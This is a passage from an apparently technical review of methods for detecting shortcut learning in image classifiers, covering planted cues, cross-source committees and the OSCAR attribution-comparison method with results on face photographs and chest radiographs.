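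Researchers can plant a cue to test whether a consensus can reveal a shortcut. For example, they could add a small mark to a fifth of the pictures in one class, retrain all the networks, and check whether removing the mark from test pictures changes the predictions. If it does but the consensus does not highlight the mark, the consensus will probably miss similar cues in real data. As a control, they could add the mark to a fifth of the pictures in every class, where it should receive almost no score. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* recommends simulations with realistic data from the field in question, and these could include a planted suppressor. A planted mark may be easier to detect than a natural cue, so a successful test is only limited evidence that the consensus would reveal natural cues.

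A second committee trained on data from another source can expose cues specific to the first. If one group of networks learned from American radiographs and another from Spanish ones, and both explained the same pictures, a marker used at only one hospital should score highly in only one consensus. Merging the two collections would not have the same effect. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that adding data does not necessarily prevent shortcuts. Comparing the two consensuses would not expose a cue common to both sources. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals too, so some of their performance on the external test may have come from shortcuts.

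Changing the pretraining works in a similar way. The researcher starts some networks from random weights, or from a network trained on other data, and checks which features remain in the consensus. The networks should have the same design, because comparing AlexNet with DenseNet-121, for example, changes both the design and the pretraining. They should also be about equally accurate. Networks without pretraining often do worse on small datasets, and a feature could disappear because they had learned less.

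Interventions on the input show whether the networks use a feature, as with the source tags and the hospital markers. Someone still has to judge whether the feature belongs to the task. We know that a picture of a horse still shows a horse without the tag, but whether a nucleotide or a gene belongs to the task may be what the researcher wants to find out.

The result also depends on how realistic the change is. In the camera example, editing only the second reading changes the output, but turning up the actual light raises both readings equally and leaves the output unchanged. A feature may be a suppressor if editing it alone changes the output but changing its real cause does not.

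### Locating a shortcut with three networks

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* introduces OSCAR, a method that compares the attributions of three networks. The first is the network under test, the second is trained for the same task on more balanced data, and the third is trained to predict a possible shortcut, such as the patient's sex. If the first network relies on that shortcut, its attributions should give more weight than the balanced network's to the regions that the third one uses.

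OSCAR divides every image into the same regions and ranks them by their average attribution. It then takes each region's median rank over the test set, which gives one list of ranks per network: T for the network under test, B for the balanced one and A for the one that predicts the attribute. The main measure is a partial correlation:

ρ = Corr(T − T̂, A − Â)

T̂ and Â are the ranks that a straight-line fit predicts from B. A high ρ means T and A have more in common than their similarity to B can explain.

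In one experiment, the networks learned to recognise blond hair from 10,000 photographs, only 50 of which showed a blond man or a woman with hair of another colour. With Grad-CAM, ρ was 0.96 for ResNet50 and 0.85 for InceptionV3. In a similar experiment on detecting fluid around the lungs in radiographs, where sex was the possible shortcut, the values were about 0.9 and 0.8. When the team increased the rare combinations to 40% of the training data, ρ became negative for the photographs and moved towards zero for the radiographs. Accuracy also rose for the group that the networks classified least accurately.

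The same experiments show why finding information in a network's internal features does not establish that the network relies on it. A simple classifier could predict a person's gender from the features of the balanced ResNet50 almost as well as from those of the biased one (areas under the ROC curve of 0.97 and 0.98), even though the balanced network relied on gender much less.

The team also tested the suspicious regions by reducing their influence on the trained ResNet50 and increasing the influence of task-related regions. For hair colour, accuracy in the worst-served group rose from 21% to 75%, while moving the same weights to other places left it at 21% on average. This test gives stronger evidence than the correlation because it changes what the network uses. On the radiographs, ResNet50's accuracy rose only from 26% to 30%, and InceptionV3's fell slightly. This may be because signs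 of a patient's sex are spread over much of the picture.

The significance test for ρ is probably too lenient. It shuffles the regions as if they were independent, but Grad-CAM's coarse maps give neighbouring regions similar scores. The images must also be aligned so that each region covers roughly the same part of the face or chest. Most importantly, OSCAR needs labels for the suspected attribute. It could have tested whether a classifier relied on the source tags in the horse pictures, but only after someone had noticed the tags and recorded which pictures had them.
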